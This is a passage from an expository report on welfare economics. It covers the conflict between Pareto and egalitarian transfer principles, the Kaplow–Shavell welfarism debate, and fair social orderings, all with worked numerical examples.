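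Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, build a transfer principle on this ordering. Suppose one person has more than another in this sense, and we move some goods from the first to the second. If the first person still has at least as much of every good as the second, the new allocation must be at least as good as the old one. In symbols, if the giver's bundle goes from g to g′ and the receiver's from r to r′, the principle applies when g + r = g′ + r′ and g ≥ g′ ≥ r′ ≥ r for every good.

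This principle is compatible with the Pareto principle when everyone has the same preferences, at least if a utility function that is increasing, concave and additive across goods can represent those preferences. We can then rank allocations by applying that function to each person's bundle and adding up the results. But Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that once two people's preferences differ, even slightly, no transitive ranking can satisfy both principles.

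The proof uses only weak Pareto. The ranking may leave some allocations unranked, and it may use people's preferences in any way, so it doesn't have to satisfy Arrow's independence condition. A single combination of preferences is also enough for a contradiction, whereas Arrow required a procedure that works for every combination.

### A cycle with rice and beans

The following example is this report's own but has the same structure as their proof for two people. Ann and Bob have the preferences described above. The last two columns show only how each ranks the four allocations.

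| Allocation | Ann's rice and beans | Bob's rice and beans | Ann's ranking, 2x + y | Bob's ranking, x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (16, 24) | (4, 20) | 56 | 44 |
| Q | (12, 24) | (8, 20) | 48 | 48 |
| R | (23, 4) | (24, 13) | 50 | 50 |
| S | (23, 8) | (24, 9) | 54 | 42 |

In P, Ann has more of both goods than Bob. If she gives him four kilos of rice, we get Q, where she still has more of both, so Q is at least as good as P. In R, Bob has more of both goods than Ann. If he gives her four kilos of beans, we get S, where he still has more of both, so S is at least as good as R.

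But Ann and Bob both prefer R to Q, and both prefer P to S. So P is better than S, S is at least as good as R, R is better than Q, and Q is at least as good as P, which makes P better than itself.

Each transfer takes the good its owner prefers and gives it to someone who cares less about it. The four kilos of rice are worth eight kilos of beans to Ann but only two to Bob. The four kilos of beans are likewise worth eight kilos of rice to Bob but only two to Ann. Together, the transfers leave both Ann and Bob worse off. The transfer principle can't reflect this, because it depends only on who has more.

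The conflict arises even when people's tastes differ much less than Ann's and Bob's. The proof starts from a bundle at which two people would trade one good for the other at slightly different rates, and finds a cycle among bundles close to it. A government that only wants to rank small reforms therefore faces the same problem. With more than two people, the proof adds a few transfers that adjust the others' bundles so that they also agree with the unanimous preferences in the cycle.

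### Which assumptions cause the conflict

The transfer principle evaluates a bundle without regard to who has it. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that this conflicts with unanimous preference even without any transfer from rich to poor. Suppose Ann has ten kilos of rice and two of beans, and Bob has two of rice and ten of beans. Ann values a basket at twice the rice plus the beans, and Bob values one at the rice plus twice the beans. Someone swaps their baskets and then adds a kilo of each good to both. Each basket now contains more food, so a rule that ignores who has which basket must count the change as an improvement. But the value of Ann's basket to her falls from 22 to 17, and so does the value of Bob's to him.

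The cycle also depends on comparing allocations with different total amounts. P and Q contain 20 kilos of rice and 44 of beans, while R and S contain 47 and 17. If there are only two people and the totals are fixed, the two principles are compatible. When Ann has at least as much of everything as Bob, she has at least half of every good. If they moved to an allocation where Bob has more of everything, she would have less than half of every good and be worse off, so they would never both prefer the move. With three or more people, Fleurbaey and Trannoy find cycles even when the totals are fixed, because the third person can hold whatever the other two do not, so the amounts those two share can still change.

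Giving one principle priority doesn't remove the conflict in Ann and Bob's case. The economist Koichi Tadenuma had studied rules of this kind, which apply either efficiency or equity first and use the other only when the first does not rank two options. Pareto doesn't rank P against Q or R against S, because in each case one person gains and the other loses. The transfer principle doesn't rank Q against R or P against S, because no transfer leads from one to the other. Only one principle ranks each of these four pairs, so either order of priority produces the same cycle.

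### Limiting transfers to people with the same tastes

If we apply the transfer principle only between people with the same preferences, it no longer applies between Ann and Bob, and the cycle disappears. The restricted principle is compatible with Pareto in a larger group where everyone has either Ann's taste or Bob's. For example, we could add up √(2x + y) for everyone with Ann's taste and √(x + 2y) for everyone with Bob's. Transfers from richer to poorer between people with the same taste then raise the sum, and so does any change that everyone prefers.

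This restriction makes the principle much weaker. If Ann had a hundred kilos of each good and Bob had one kilo of each, the restricted principle would give us no reason to move any food from her to him. It also leaves the old problem of scale unsolved, because we could double all the numbers for people with Bob's taste and still satisfy both principles.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy instead keep the Pareto principle and use the idea of having more of everything only to pick out the best allocations. These are the efficient ones in which nobody has more of everything than anyone else. To rank all other allocations, they fix the proportions of a reference stock of goods, for example equal amounts of rice and beans. An allocation's score is the largest such stock that we could divide in one of these best ways without making anyone better off than they are in that allocation.

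P scores 26, because Ann and Bob are each exactly as well off as in P if Ann gets 26 kilos of rice and four of beans, and Bob gets the other 22 kilos of beans. R and S both score 25, and Q scores 24. The scores agree with the two unanimous preferences, but Ann's gift of rice to Bob now lowers the score, and Bob's gift of beans to Ann leaves it unchanged. The ranking also depends on the reference stock. If the stock contains twice as much rice as beans, R scores higher than P.

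### Weakening the Pareto principle

An egalitarian might prefer to keep the transfers. Any complete ranking must then place Q at least as high as R, or S at least as high as P, and so overrule at least one preference that Ann and Bob share.

Sprumont (2012), in *Resource egalitarianism with a dash of efficiency*, replaces Pareto with a weaker condition called consensus. Under consensus, one allocation is better than another if everybody thinks that everybody's bundle is better in it. Ann, for example, must prefer her own new bundle to her old one and Bob's new bundle to his old one. Sprumont proves that consensus is compatible with the requirement to reduce any inequality in which one person has more of everything than another, and describes a family of leximin rules that satisfy both.

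Consensus does not apply to either of the unanimous preferences in the cycle. Bob prefers R to Q for his own sake, but by his formula Ann's bundle is worth 60 in Q and 31 in R. Ann prefers P to S for her own sake, but by her formula Bob's bundle is worth 28 in P and 57 in S.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy had conjectured that weakening Pareto would not help unless the weaker version applied only when one bundle contains more of everything than the other. This seems too pessimistic. Ann and Bob both prefer eight kilos of each good to ten kilos of rice and one of beans. Consensus can therefore rank giving them both the first bundle above giving them both the second, even though the first contains less rice.

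Sakamoto (2018), in *Equity Criteria Based on the Dominance Principle and Individual Preferences*, refines this approach with rules that use the worst evaluation anyone gives of a person's situation. In our example, let Ann and Bob each score a bundle by the number t for which they would like t kilos of each good just as much as the bundle. We take the lower of the two scores for each bundle, and then apply maximin. The results are 13 for S, 12 for Q, 10.3 for R and 9.3 for P. Both transfers count as improvements, but the resulting ranking contradicts both unanimous preferences. R scores low only because Bob gives a low score to Ann's 23 kilos of rice and four of beans, which suit her well. The rule uses everyone's tastes but still applies one index to all bundles, and it is hard to see why Bob's opinion should matter for how well off Ann is.

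### Changing who counts as better off

We could also ask whether the person with more goods is really better off. Bosmans, Lauwers and Ooghe (2006), in *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*, use the social ranking itself to decide who is better off. One bundle is better than another if society would rather give everybody the first than the second. A transfer to someone who is at least as well off as the giver by this standard must make things worse.

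They combine this principle with three other requirements: more of any good is better, it doesn't matter which person has which bundle, and the ranking is given by a sum of smooth functions, one for each person's bundle. They prove that society must then score each bundle by multiplying the amount of each transferable good by a fixed weight, adding these up, and adding a term for characteristics that can't be moved between people, such as health. It must then apply an increasing, strictly concave function to each score and add up the results.

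The weights have to be fixed. Suppose two people hold different bundles that society considers equally good. A small transfer of rice in either direction makes one person better off than the other, so both transfers must be bad. Both can be bad only if a little more rice adds the same amount to the social total in both bundles. The same is true of beans, so society must trade rice for beans at the same rate in both bundles. A further step in the proof shows that this rate is also the same at every level of well-being.

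This formula brings back the index problem when applied to Ann and Bob. If rice and beans have equal weights, Ann and Bob score 40 and 24 in P, 36 and 28 in Q, 27 and 37 in R, and 31 and 33 in S. Each pair adds up to 64, so the ranking depends only on how equal the two scores are. S comes first, followed by Q, R and P, which again contradicts both unanimous preferences. Even if we listed taste among the characteristics that can't be moved, it could only add a fixed amount to a person's score, not change the weights.

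Bosmans and colleagues assume that people are identical except for their bundles, so their principle makes most sense where tastes don't matter. If income is the only transferable good, for example, their formula corrects for a need by the same sum at every income level. Arrow's haemophiliac could count as being as well off as a healthy person with $4,000 less. With several goods, fixed weights give odd results even when people have the same tastes. If the weights are equal, bundles of (1, 3) and (3, 1) count as just as good as two bundles of (2, 2), although most people would rather have some of each good than nearly all of one.

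### How a Rawlsian can reply

A Rawlsian can keep the index and accept that it sometimes goes against what everyone wants. On Rawls's view, people are responsible for fitting their aims to a fair share, so Ann and Bob both preferring R to Q doesn't show that R is more just. Fleurbaey and Trannoy also think we should sometimes set preferences aside. They doubt that we would want to judge anyone's welfare by what poor people would accept for a kidney and what rich people would pay, even though we can learn both from a black market. In other cases we don't know people's preferences well enough. Many countries have no market for postgraduate education, for instance, so nobody can observe what people would give up for it.

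Neither reason applies to rice and beans, but a Rawlsian can also deny that justice concerns how such goods are divided. As Arrow notes, Rawls meant his principles for choosing institutions, not for judging each allocation of goods. A just society could give Ann and Bob fair incomes and let them buy what they like. If the index counts only these incomes, Ann and Bob can both accept the trader's offer without lowering the index or making society less just.

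This is a good answer for goods that people can buy. Fleurbaey and Trannoy avoid prices partly because important goods such as health and education often have no market. The same is true of authority at work, which is on Rawls's list. Suppose Ann would give up two units of authority for one of income, and Bob would give up two units of income for one of authority. A reform could then give each of them more of the good they value more and still leave the worst-off person with a lower index, as the trader did with rice and beans.

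The Rawlsian would have to call this reform unjust even though everyone wants it. She could add that justice is not the only thing that matters, and that society might reasonably adopt the reform anyway. But then her index no longer determines which outcome is best overall. If she does use it to decide, she faces the objection that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raised in 2001 against all non-welfarist standards, which is that following them can make everyone worse off.

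## 2001 to 2004: the argument that only welfarism respects unanimous preferences

Many people think a good society should do more than make its members well off. They may also want wrongdoers to make up for the harm they cause, or rewards to go to those who deserve them. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued that anyone who gives such aims weight beyond their effect on well-being must sometimes favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. If they are right, the Rawlsian's trouble with rice and beans is one case of a much more general problem.

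### The proof

Suppose a social welfare function F assigns a number to every outcome and depends on something besides people's utilities. Then there must be two outcomes, x and y, such that each person has the same utility in both but F(x) is greater than F(y). Otherwise, we could work out F from the utilities alone.

Giving each person in outcome y a small extra amount, ε, of a good that everyone wants more of, such as money, produces a new outcome, y′. Kaplow and Shavell assume that F is continuous in this good, so F(y′) approaches F(y) as ε shrinks. Since F(x) exceeds F(y), it also exceeds F(y′) if ε is small enough. But everyone prefers y′ to y and is as well off in y as in x, so everyone prefers y′ to x. F therefore ranks x above an outcome that everyone prefers, which violates even the weak Pareto principle.

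Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, apply this to corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers must compensate their victims. Suppose a careless driver does $1,000 of damage to a cyclist. In a regime called Fair, the driver pays the cyclist $1,000. In Unfair, the driver pays a $1,000 fine and the cyclist gets $1,000 from social insurance, so both are as well off as in Fair. Unfair-II is the same as Unfair, except that it costs slightly less to run and everybody gets an extra cent. Someone who gives corrective justice real weight ranks Fair above Unfair, and a cent each is too little to change that ranking, so she also ranks Fair above Unfair-II, even though everyone is a cent better off in Unfair-II.

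The example assumes that neither the driver nor the cyclist minds where the money comes from. If the cyclist were upset that the driver paid her nothing, her utility would fall, and the insurance would have to pay her more than $1,000 to make up for it. A welfarist counts such feelings like any others. Kaplow and Shavell also think that principles of fairness are useful, since drivers who expect to pay for accidents take more care, and children who learn to be fair grow up less opportunistic. They deny only that fairness matters apart from its effects on welfare.

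The proof also applies to the index of goods from the previous section. Suppose the index gives rice and beans a weight of 1 per kilo, and Ann and Bob each have ten kilos of both, for an index of 20. Ann finds 15 kilos of rice alone just as good as her bundle, and Bob finds 15 kilos of beans alone just as good as his. With another half kilo of rice each, they both prefer their new bundles to the original ones. But the new bundles have an index of only 15.5, so maximin applied to the index ranks the original allocation higher.

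Kaplow and Shavell also give an argument that doesn't assume continuity. Suppose everyone is equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, and everyone faces the same costs. Then any law gives everyone the same expected utility. If lawsuits between drivers and victims serve corrective justice but leave the average person worse off than insurance would, they leave everyone worse off. Kaplow and Shavell think this case matters because, under the Golden Rule and Rawls's veil of ignorance, people also judge principles as if they were all in the same position.

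However, people in this case are worse off only in expectation. After the accidents, some victims may be glad they can sue, so the argument relies on applying the Pareto principle to lotteries, as Harsanyi did. It also shows little about societies where some people drive and others walk.

### Does a cent outweigh any amount of unfairness?

Howard Chang, a law professor, attacked the assumption of continuity while the 2001 article was still a working paper. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), he points out that without continuity, a rule can use fairness to break ties. Suppose we rank outcomes by total utility and, when totals are equal, prefer the outcome in which wrongdoers pay. This rule ranks Fair above Unfair but below Unfair-II, and it never goes against a unanimous preference.

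Kaplow and Shavell reply that a principle isn't worth taking seriously if a billionth of a cent can outweigh it. Their proof still works if someone gives fairness only a trillionth of the weight of administrative costs, because F is still continuous. She can escape the proof only by letting the tiniest saving override any amount of unfairness everywhere that fairness matters.

This is a good reply to the tie-breaking rule, but Chang had also constructed rules that give fairness much more weight. He treats the outcome that a fairness principle picks as a right, which people can waive only if everyone agrees. If the principle picks Fair, Fair ranks above every outcome that isn't better for everyone, however large the gains to most people. Everyone gains a cent in Unfair-II, so fairness counts for nothing there, but only because everyone would waive the right.

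Kaplow and Shavell object that such a rule gives one person a veto. They imagine Bill, the richest man in a society where everyone else is close to starvation. A reform would rescue the others but cost Bill a cent and trivially violate one of his rights. Chang answers that no reasonable principle of fairness would pick the starving society, so Bill would have no right to it. That answers the example, but the rule still has a strange jump. No amount of unfairness counts against a reform that benefits everyone, but fairness can block a reform altogether if it costs one person a cent. Someone who thinks unanimous consent is morally special will accept this, and Kaplow and Shavell give her little reason to reject it.

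### Sen's prude and the right to a private choice

We could question the Pareto principle instead of giving up continuity. Sen argued in 1970 that the principle conflicts with even a minimal right to make private choices. In a version of his example, there is one copy of a racy novel. Petra, a prude, most wants nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let Leo enjoy it. Leo most wants Petra to read it, because he thinks it would do her good, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

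If Petra's reading is her own business, then it is better that nobody reads the book than that Petra does. If Leo's reading is his own business, then it is better that Leo reads it than that nobody does. But both of them prefer Petra reading it to Leo reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better too. These three judgements form a cycle, so we have to give up one of the rights or the Pareto principle.

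The example uses only preference orderings and doesn't need continuity. It suggests that unanimity can be a poor guide when people have preferences about one another's lives. Petra's wish to keep Leo from the book doesn't seem to be a reason for anything, and some philosophers would leave out such "external" preferences.

Kaplow and Shavell think that excluding external preferences would leave out too much. Love for one's children and enjoyment of company are external preferences, and so is disapproval of bad behaviour, which helps to prevent it. Ignoring a preference can also backfire. If we don't count the pleasure a sadist takes in cruelty, he looks worse off than he is, and an egalitarian rule may give him more money, some of which he can spend on cruelty. They would count all preferences and explain our dislike of the nasty ones by the harm they tend to do.

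A welfarist can also reply that she cares about well-being, which isn't always the same as getting what one wants. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (*In Defense of Welfarism*, 2002) accept Sen's point that people may be badly informed or may have adapted their desires to hardship. They think welfarism needs an account of well-being that corrects for this and covers every aspect of a good life, and admit that their axioms would be much less appealing without one. On such an account, Petra may be no worse off if Leo reads the book. Reading it herself may well be worse for her, so the Pareto principle would no longer favour her reading it.

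This removes the conflict, but it also weakens the original argument, in which fairness seemed bad because it could overrule what everyone wants. A welfarist who overrules Petra and Leo for the sake of their well-being also overrules what everyone wants, and she has to rely on a judgment about what is good for Petra that Petra might not accept.

Chang would let Petra waive her right. If Leo is otherwise going to read the novel, she may agree to read it in his place, and then her reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If Leo can't read it, perhaps because he doesn't know the language, Petra has no reason to agree, and the ranking of those two outcomes reverses. Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd, because Leo reading the book is an outcome nobody will choose in either case. Chang's answer makes sense as an account of what Petra and Leo may fairly agree to, but it is harder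 to accept as an account of which outcome is better, since neither outcome has changed.

### Unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs

People with opposite goals can also support the same policy because they disagree about the facts. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a new road. Ann wants more visitors and thinks the road will bring them. Ben wants fewer and thinks it will carry them past the town. Both favour the road, but one of them will be disappointed. Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity".

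Bets are a simpler case. Ann and Ben have 50 coins each, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their number of coins. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. They consider a bet in which Ben gives Ann 30 coins if it rains and Ann gives Ben 30 if it doesn't. Each expects a utility of 0.8 × √80 + 0.2 × √20 = 8.0 with the bet, compared with √50 = 7.1 without it, so both want to make it. But whatever the weather, one of them ends up with 80 coins and the other with 20. The sum of their utilities falls from 14.1 to 13.4, and the lower of the two utilities falls from 7.1 to 4.5.

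A utilitarian who knows all this expects a sum of 13.4 from the bet, whatever she believes about the weather. If she ranks prospects by the expected sum, she has to reject a bet that everyone prefers.

This doesn't refute the main proof, which compares complete descriptions of outcomes and adds a little money to one of them. The proof involves no uncertainty, so a welfarist can follow Broome and apply the Pareto principle to such outcomes but not to bets. The accident example also still holds, because everyone in it faces the same odds and knows them. But the effects of real laws are uncertain, and people disagree about them. An official who uses her own best estimate of the odds will sometimes reject a policy that everyone prefers to the one she chooses, even if she cares only about utility.

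She can reply that Ann and Ben can't both be right about the rain. If they agreed on the odds, at most one of them would want the bet. This defence is reasonable, and probably the best a welfarist has, but it commits her to correcting people's beliefs while taking their tastes as they are.

### The comment of 2003 and the reply

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment also titled *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, asked how much follows from the premises. They accepted that the result holds for a single profile, meaning one list of everybody's utility functions. But social choice theorists call a rule welfarist only if it ranks utilities in the same way for every possible profile. To prove that the Pareto principle requires welfarism in this stronger sense, Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

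Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in their reply under the same title, agreed with this but called it irrelevant to their purpose. They wanted to show that a given society shouldn't give weight to anything except utility. That would rule out corrective justice, the principle that the punishment should fit the crime, and the view that society should look at people's capabilities instead of their utilities. Defenders of these principles wouldn't be satisfied if every society ignored them, even if different societies used different welfarist formulas. Kaplow and Shavell added that they find the further assumptions compelling anyway.

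Each side is right about its own question. The narrower result is enough to settle whether corrective justice can count for anything in itself. But the difference matters a great deal when people have different tastes, because the proof doesn't cover the choice of utility scale.

### The two conditions of welfarism

Welfarism in the standard sense combines two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes by the information they exclude.

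The first is Pareto indifference, under which outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in them. This excludes other information about outcomes, such as whether the driver or the state paid the cyclist. A rule could still use information about people, for example by counting Dev's utility double because he is ill.

The second condition is independence. The only information about people that may affect the ranking of two outcomes is their utility levels in those two outcomes. This excludes facts such as Dev's illness, but on its own it would still allow us to favour an outcome because it contains more freedom. Unlike Arrow's independence condition, it allows us to compare Ann's utility with Ben's.

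Blackorby and colleagues show how the conditions work together, using a weaker form of independence that lets the ranking of two outcomes depend on everything about those two outcomes, including people's health. Suppose Dev is ill in outcomes x and y. He has a utility of 4 in x and 7 in y, and Ann has 10 in x and 6 in y. If we count Dev's utility double because he is ill, y ranks higher, by 20 to 18. If he were healthy, we would count his utility once, and x would rank higher, by 14 to 13. Suppose there are two more outcomes, z and w, with the same utilities as x and y respectively, but with Dev healthy in both. By Pareto indifference, z is as good as x and w is as good as y, so w must rank above z. By independence, w must also rank above z in a society where x and y are different or don't exist. So Dev's health can affect the ranking only through his utility.

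The argument relies on outcomes in which Dev is healthy. If we consider only outcomes in which he is ill, a rule can double his weight and still satisfy both Pareto indifference and this weaker form of independence. A welfarist can reply that a good principle should also apply to imaginary cases, and Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about moral argument in general.

### What the proof leaves open

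Kaplow and Shavell's proof supports the first condition, Pareto indifference, by showing that any continuous rule that satisfies the weak Pareto principle must also satisfy it. Blackorby and colleagues reach the same condition without continuity, from the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. If everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, neither is better for anybody, so a complete ranking must rank them equally.

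Neither argument supports the second condition, as the example of Ann and Ben's ten apples and ten pears shows. We earlier scored each basket by the fraction of all the fruit that its owner would find as good as the basket. We can rank divisions by the lower of the two scores. This rule is continuous, and if Ann and Ben both prefer one division to another, both scores are higher in the preferred division, so the lower score is too. The rule therefore passes Kaplow and Shavell's test, even though it compares shares of fruit rather than satisfaction.

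Now suppose Ann comes to like pears as much as apples, so each pear gives her three points instead of one. She gets no pears in either division in the table, so her utilities there don't change.

| Division | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Ann's score, pears worth 1 | Ann's score, pears worth 3 | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 10 apples, Ben 10 pears | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
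| Ann 8 apples, Ben 2 apples and 10 pears | 24 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With Ann's old tastes, the second division ranks higher because its lower score is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first. With her new tastes, the first ranks higher because its lower score is still 0.5, while the second's is now 0.4. The four utilities are the same in both cases, so the rule violates independence and isn't welfarist in the standard sense.

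The plain sum of utilities also passes Kaplow and Shavell's test. So does the sum with Ben's utility squared, which ranks different divisions first, and so does maximin on any continuous scale. The proof therefore doesn't determine which scale to use, or whether to add the utilities at all. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that they don't restrict the choice. On their definition, society could be utilitarian or egalitarian, or could give more to Joe because he is tall, though they add that the spirit of their arguments would narrow the range of plausible rules.

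Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, argues that preferences can never settle this choice. Combining utilities requires deciding whose utilities count and how to combine them, and both decisions are judgements about fairness. Most economists leave out the preferences of animals, for instance, and Hockett suspects that the animals' failure to ask for inclusion is not the only reason.

Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, goes further and claims that the Pareto argument gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics. He imagines someone who believes that everyone's well-being depends only on the number of potatoes in the Grand Canyon, and who therefore counts every extra potato there as a Pareto improvement. This person could use Kaplow and Shavell's proof unchanged, so the proof clearly can't establish what well-being is. But Taggart's conclusion seems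 too strong. Someone who believes in both corrective justice and the Pareto principle learns from the proof that she must choose between them, because giving justice a steady weight of its own conflicts with the Pareto principle. She may still decide to keep corrective justice and let everyone lose a cent for it.

Whether to accept independence depends on what the utilities in the table mean. If they measure how well Ann's life is going, it is hard to see why her new liking for pears she doesn't have should affect her share. If they only represent her preference ordering, we learn nothing from her utility of 30 until we compare it with her utility for something else, such as all the fruit, and we can't make that comparison if we accept independence.

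## 1978 to 2011: ranking outcomes by fair shares instead of utilities

By the end of the 1970s, economists studying fair division had rules that used only preference orderings and shares of the available goods. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet turned two of these rules into complete rankings of outcomes.

### Equal budgets and equal fractions

Let Ω be the total stock of each good and n the number of people. Under the equal-budget rule, prices are set so that everyone can choose their favourite bundle among those that cost no more than an equal share of the stock, Ω/n, without the choices adding up to more than Ω. Dworkin's auction leads to the same outcome, in which nobody envies anyone else.

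Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*, proposed another rule, which selects efficient allocations where everyone finds their own bundle exactly as good as the same fraction λ of the total resources Ω. In the fruit example, this gives Ann eight apples and Ben everything else, with λ = 0.6. The fraction can't be below 1/n, because everyone would then prefer an equal split and the allocation wouldn't be efficient. So everyone does at least as well as with an equal split.

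However, this equal-fraction rule can leave someone envious if there are three or more people. Suppose Cleo, who values an apple at two pears, joins Ann and Ben, and the three share 23 apples and 23 pears. The rule gives Ann 12 apples, Cleo 11 apples and 5 pears, and Ben 18 pears. Each of them finds this as good as nine apples and nine pears. But Ann values an apple at three pears, so she prefers Cleo's basket, worth 38 pears to her, to her own, worth 36.

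With equal budgets, an apple costs as much as two pears. Ann and Cleo get 11½ apples each, Ben gets all the pears, and nobody envies anybody. But Ann has half an apple less than before, so she is worse off. A defender of equal fractions can ask why her envy of Cleo should matter if removing it makes her worse off. A defender of equal budgets can answer that Cleo's basket was larger partly because Ben got less, 18 pears instead of the 23 he has now.

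Pazner and Schmeidler also applied their rule to economies with production, where differences in skill can rule out an efficient allocation without envy.

### From choosing the best allocation to ranking them all

Both rules pick out the best allocations but don't distinguish among the others, so they are little help to a government that can't reach any of the best ones. The government may not know people's preferences or skills, may have to start from the status quo, or may have only one tax rate to adjust. We could call the selected allocations good and all others equally bad, but this would violate the Pareto principle, since everyone may prefer one "bad" allocation to another.

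Fleurbaey and Maniquet therefore look for a complete ranking. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, they give each person a score, λᵢ, the fraction of the stock that the person finds as good as their own bundle, and apply leximin to the scores. Pazner and Schmeidler had already described a version that uses maximin.

In the fruit example, equal fractions ranks first. Equal budgets and the equal split have the same lowest score, 0.5, but equal budgets ranks second because it gives Ann 0.75. Halving the apples ranks last because it gives Ann only 0.375.

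The equal-budget rule also has a corresponding ranking, which *Two Criteria for Social Decisions* (Fleurbaey 2004) compares with the equal-fraction ranking. To score an allocation, we calculate the budget each person would need, at given prices, to be as well off as they are under that allocation, and divide it by the value of the whole stock at those prices. We then choose the prices that make the smallest of these shares as large as possible, and that share is the allocation's score.

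### Ann and Bob's rice and beans

In the earlier example of Ann and Bob, combining the Pareto principle with the transfer principle produced a cycle among P, Q, R and S. Ann values a bundle of x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans at 2x + y, and Bob values it at x + 2y.

The four allocations don't all use the same amounts of food, so we choose a reference bundle. A person's score is the number of reference bundles they would find as good as what they have. The table shows the scores for the reference bundle (1, 1), which has one kilo each of rice and beans, and for (2, 1), which has two kilos of rice and one of beans. We calculated these scores and the other worked examples in this section ourselves.

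| Allocation | Ann's score, reference (1, 1) | Bob's score, reference (1, 1) | Ann's score, reference (2, 1) | Bob's score, reference (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18.7 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| Q | 16.0 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| R | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| S | 18.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 10.5 |

With (1, 1) as the reference, the order from best to worst is R, Q, P, S. With (2, 1), it is P, S, R, Q. Both orders rank R above Q and P above S, as Ann and Bob do, and neither contains a cycle. But only one of the two transfers is an improvement in each order. With (1, 1), Ann's gift of rice to Bob, which leads from P to Q, is an improvement, and Bob's gift of beans to Ann, which leads from R to S, makes things worse. With (2, 1), the reverse is true.

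Who counts as worse off therefore depends on the reference bundle. In R, Ann and Bob are equally well off by the (1, 1) scores, but Ann is clearly worse off by the (2, 1) scores. Ann likes rice, so a reference bundle with more rice is worth more to her, and a smaller multiple of it is as good for her as what she has. P ranks above R once the reference bundle contains about one and a half times as much rice as beans.

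The person with more of everything may also count as worse off. In S, Bob has 24 kilos of rice and 9 of beans, and Ann has 23 and 8, but with (1, 1) as the reference, Bob scores 14 and Ann 18. Fleurbaey and Maniquet accept this and think it looks much less strange once we consider people's preferences. Bob's bundle is mostly rice, which he doesn't much care for, while Ann's suits her well.

The choice of reference makes no difference when one person's indifference curve, the line through all the bundles they find equally good, lies entirely above another's, because the first person then has the higher score for any reference bundle. But Ann's and Bob's curves cross in all four allocations, so either of them can count as the worse off, depending on the reference. Cato and Fleurbaey later proposed fair rankings that use such nested curves and leave some pairs of allocations unranked, because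 a complete ranking includes strong value judgements that people might not find plausible.

The equal-budget ranking gives another order. Suppose the stock contains equal amounts of rice and beans, and that rice costs 44 cents a kilo and beans 56 cents. To be as well off as in P, Ann would need 28 kilos of rice and Bob 22 kilos of beans, either of which costs $12.32. At any other prices, one of them would need less than this share of the stock's value. One kilo of each good costs a dollar, so P scores about 12.3, compared with 12.5 for R, 12 for Q and 11.8 for S. The order is R, P, Q, S, and neither gift is an improvement. Both gifts are wasteful because they take food from the person who values it more. Fleurbaey finds that the equal-budget ranking is slightly more sensitive to efficiency, while the equal-fraction ranking favours an equal split more directly.

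He derives both rankings from the idea that one allocation is at least as good as another if every bundle in it contains more of every good than the other's average bundle. Without restrictions, this idea conflicts with the Pareto principle, because everyone may prefer their bundles in the other allocation. If we apply it only when the better allocation is an equal split and the other gives one person the smallest amount of every good, it leads to the equal-fraction ranking. If we apply a version of it only when the better allocation is efficient, it leads to the equal-budget ranking.

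Fleurbaey prefers the equal-fraction ranking when some people prefer extremes to mixtures, for example all rice or all beans to some of each. Then the equal-budget ranking can favour a very unequal division between two people who rank all the bundles that the stock allows in the same way. The equal-fraction ranking still puts first an allocation that leaves nobody worse off than an equal split would.

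### Which of Arrow's conditions must go?

The equal-fraction ranking is complete and transitive, never goes against a unanimous preference and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, it therefore violates the independence condition, under which the social ranking of P and Q may depend only on how each person ranks the two.

An example with (1, 1) as the reference shows the violation. Ann prefers P, Bob prefers Q, and Q ranks higher because the lowest of the four scores is Bob's in P. Suppose Bob comes to value a kilo of beans as much as nine kilos of rice. He still prefers Q to P, but his 20 kilos of beans raise his score to 18.4 in P and 18.8 in Q. The lowest score is then Ann's 16 in Q, so P ranks higher, even though Ann and Bob have the same preferences between P and Q as before.

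Fleurbaey and Maniquet replace Arrow's condition with a weaker one that Bengt Hansson proposed in 1973. It lets the ranking of two allocations depend on people's entire indifference curves through their bundles in those allocations, but not on their other indifference curves. This is enough to find everyone's score, which depends only on where each curve meets the line of reference bundles. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2007), in *Fair social orderings*, use the shape of these curves to avoid impossibility results like Arrow's.

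They keep the weaker condition partly for simplicity and partly because of the view that people are responsible for their own tastes. In their chapter in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, they argue that the distribution of goods should depend on preferences as little as the Pareto principle allows. Arrow's condition would restrict the role of preferences too much, because no acceptable ranking satisfies it.

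None of this requires comparable utilities, since rescaling a person's utilities leaves their indifference curves unchanged. Fleurbaey and Maniquet firmly reject the objection that anyone who decides between Ann and Bob is comparing their utilities. Someone can cut a cake into equal pieces without knowing how much anyone enjoys cake. A utilitarian might recommend the same division, but that doesn't make the person cutting the cake a utilitarian, just as agreeing with utilitarians about free markets doesn't make a libertarian one.

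This seems right, although Fleurbaey and Maniquet themselves say that they compare people's indifference curves, and Bob counts as worse off than Ann in S partly because of the reference bundle.

### How slight aversion to inequality becomes absolute priority

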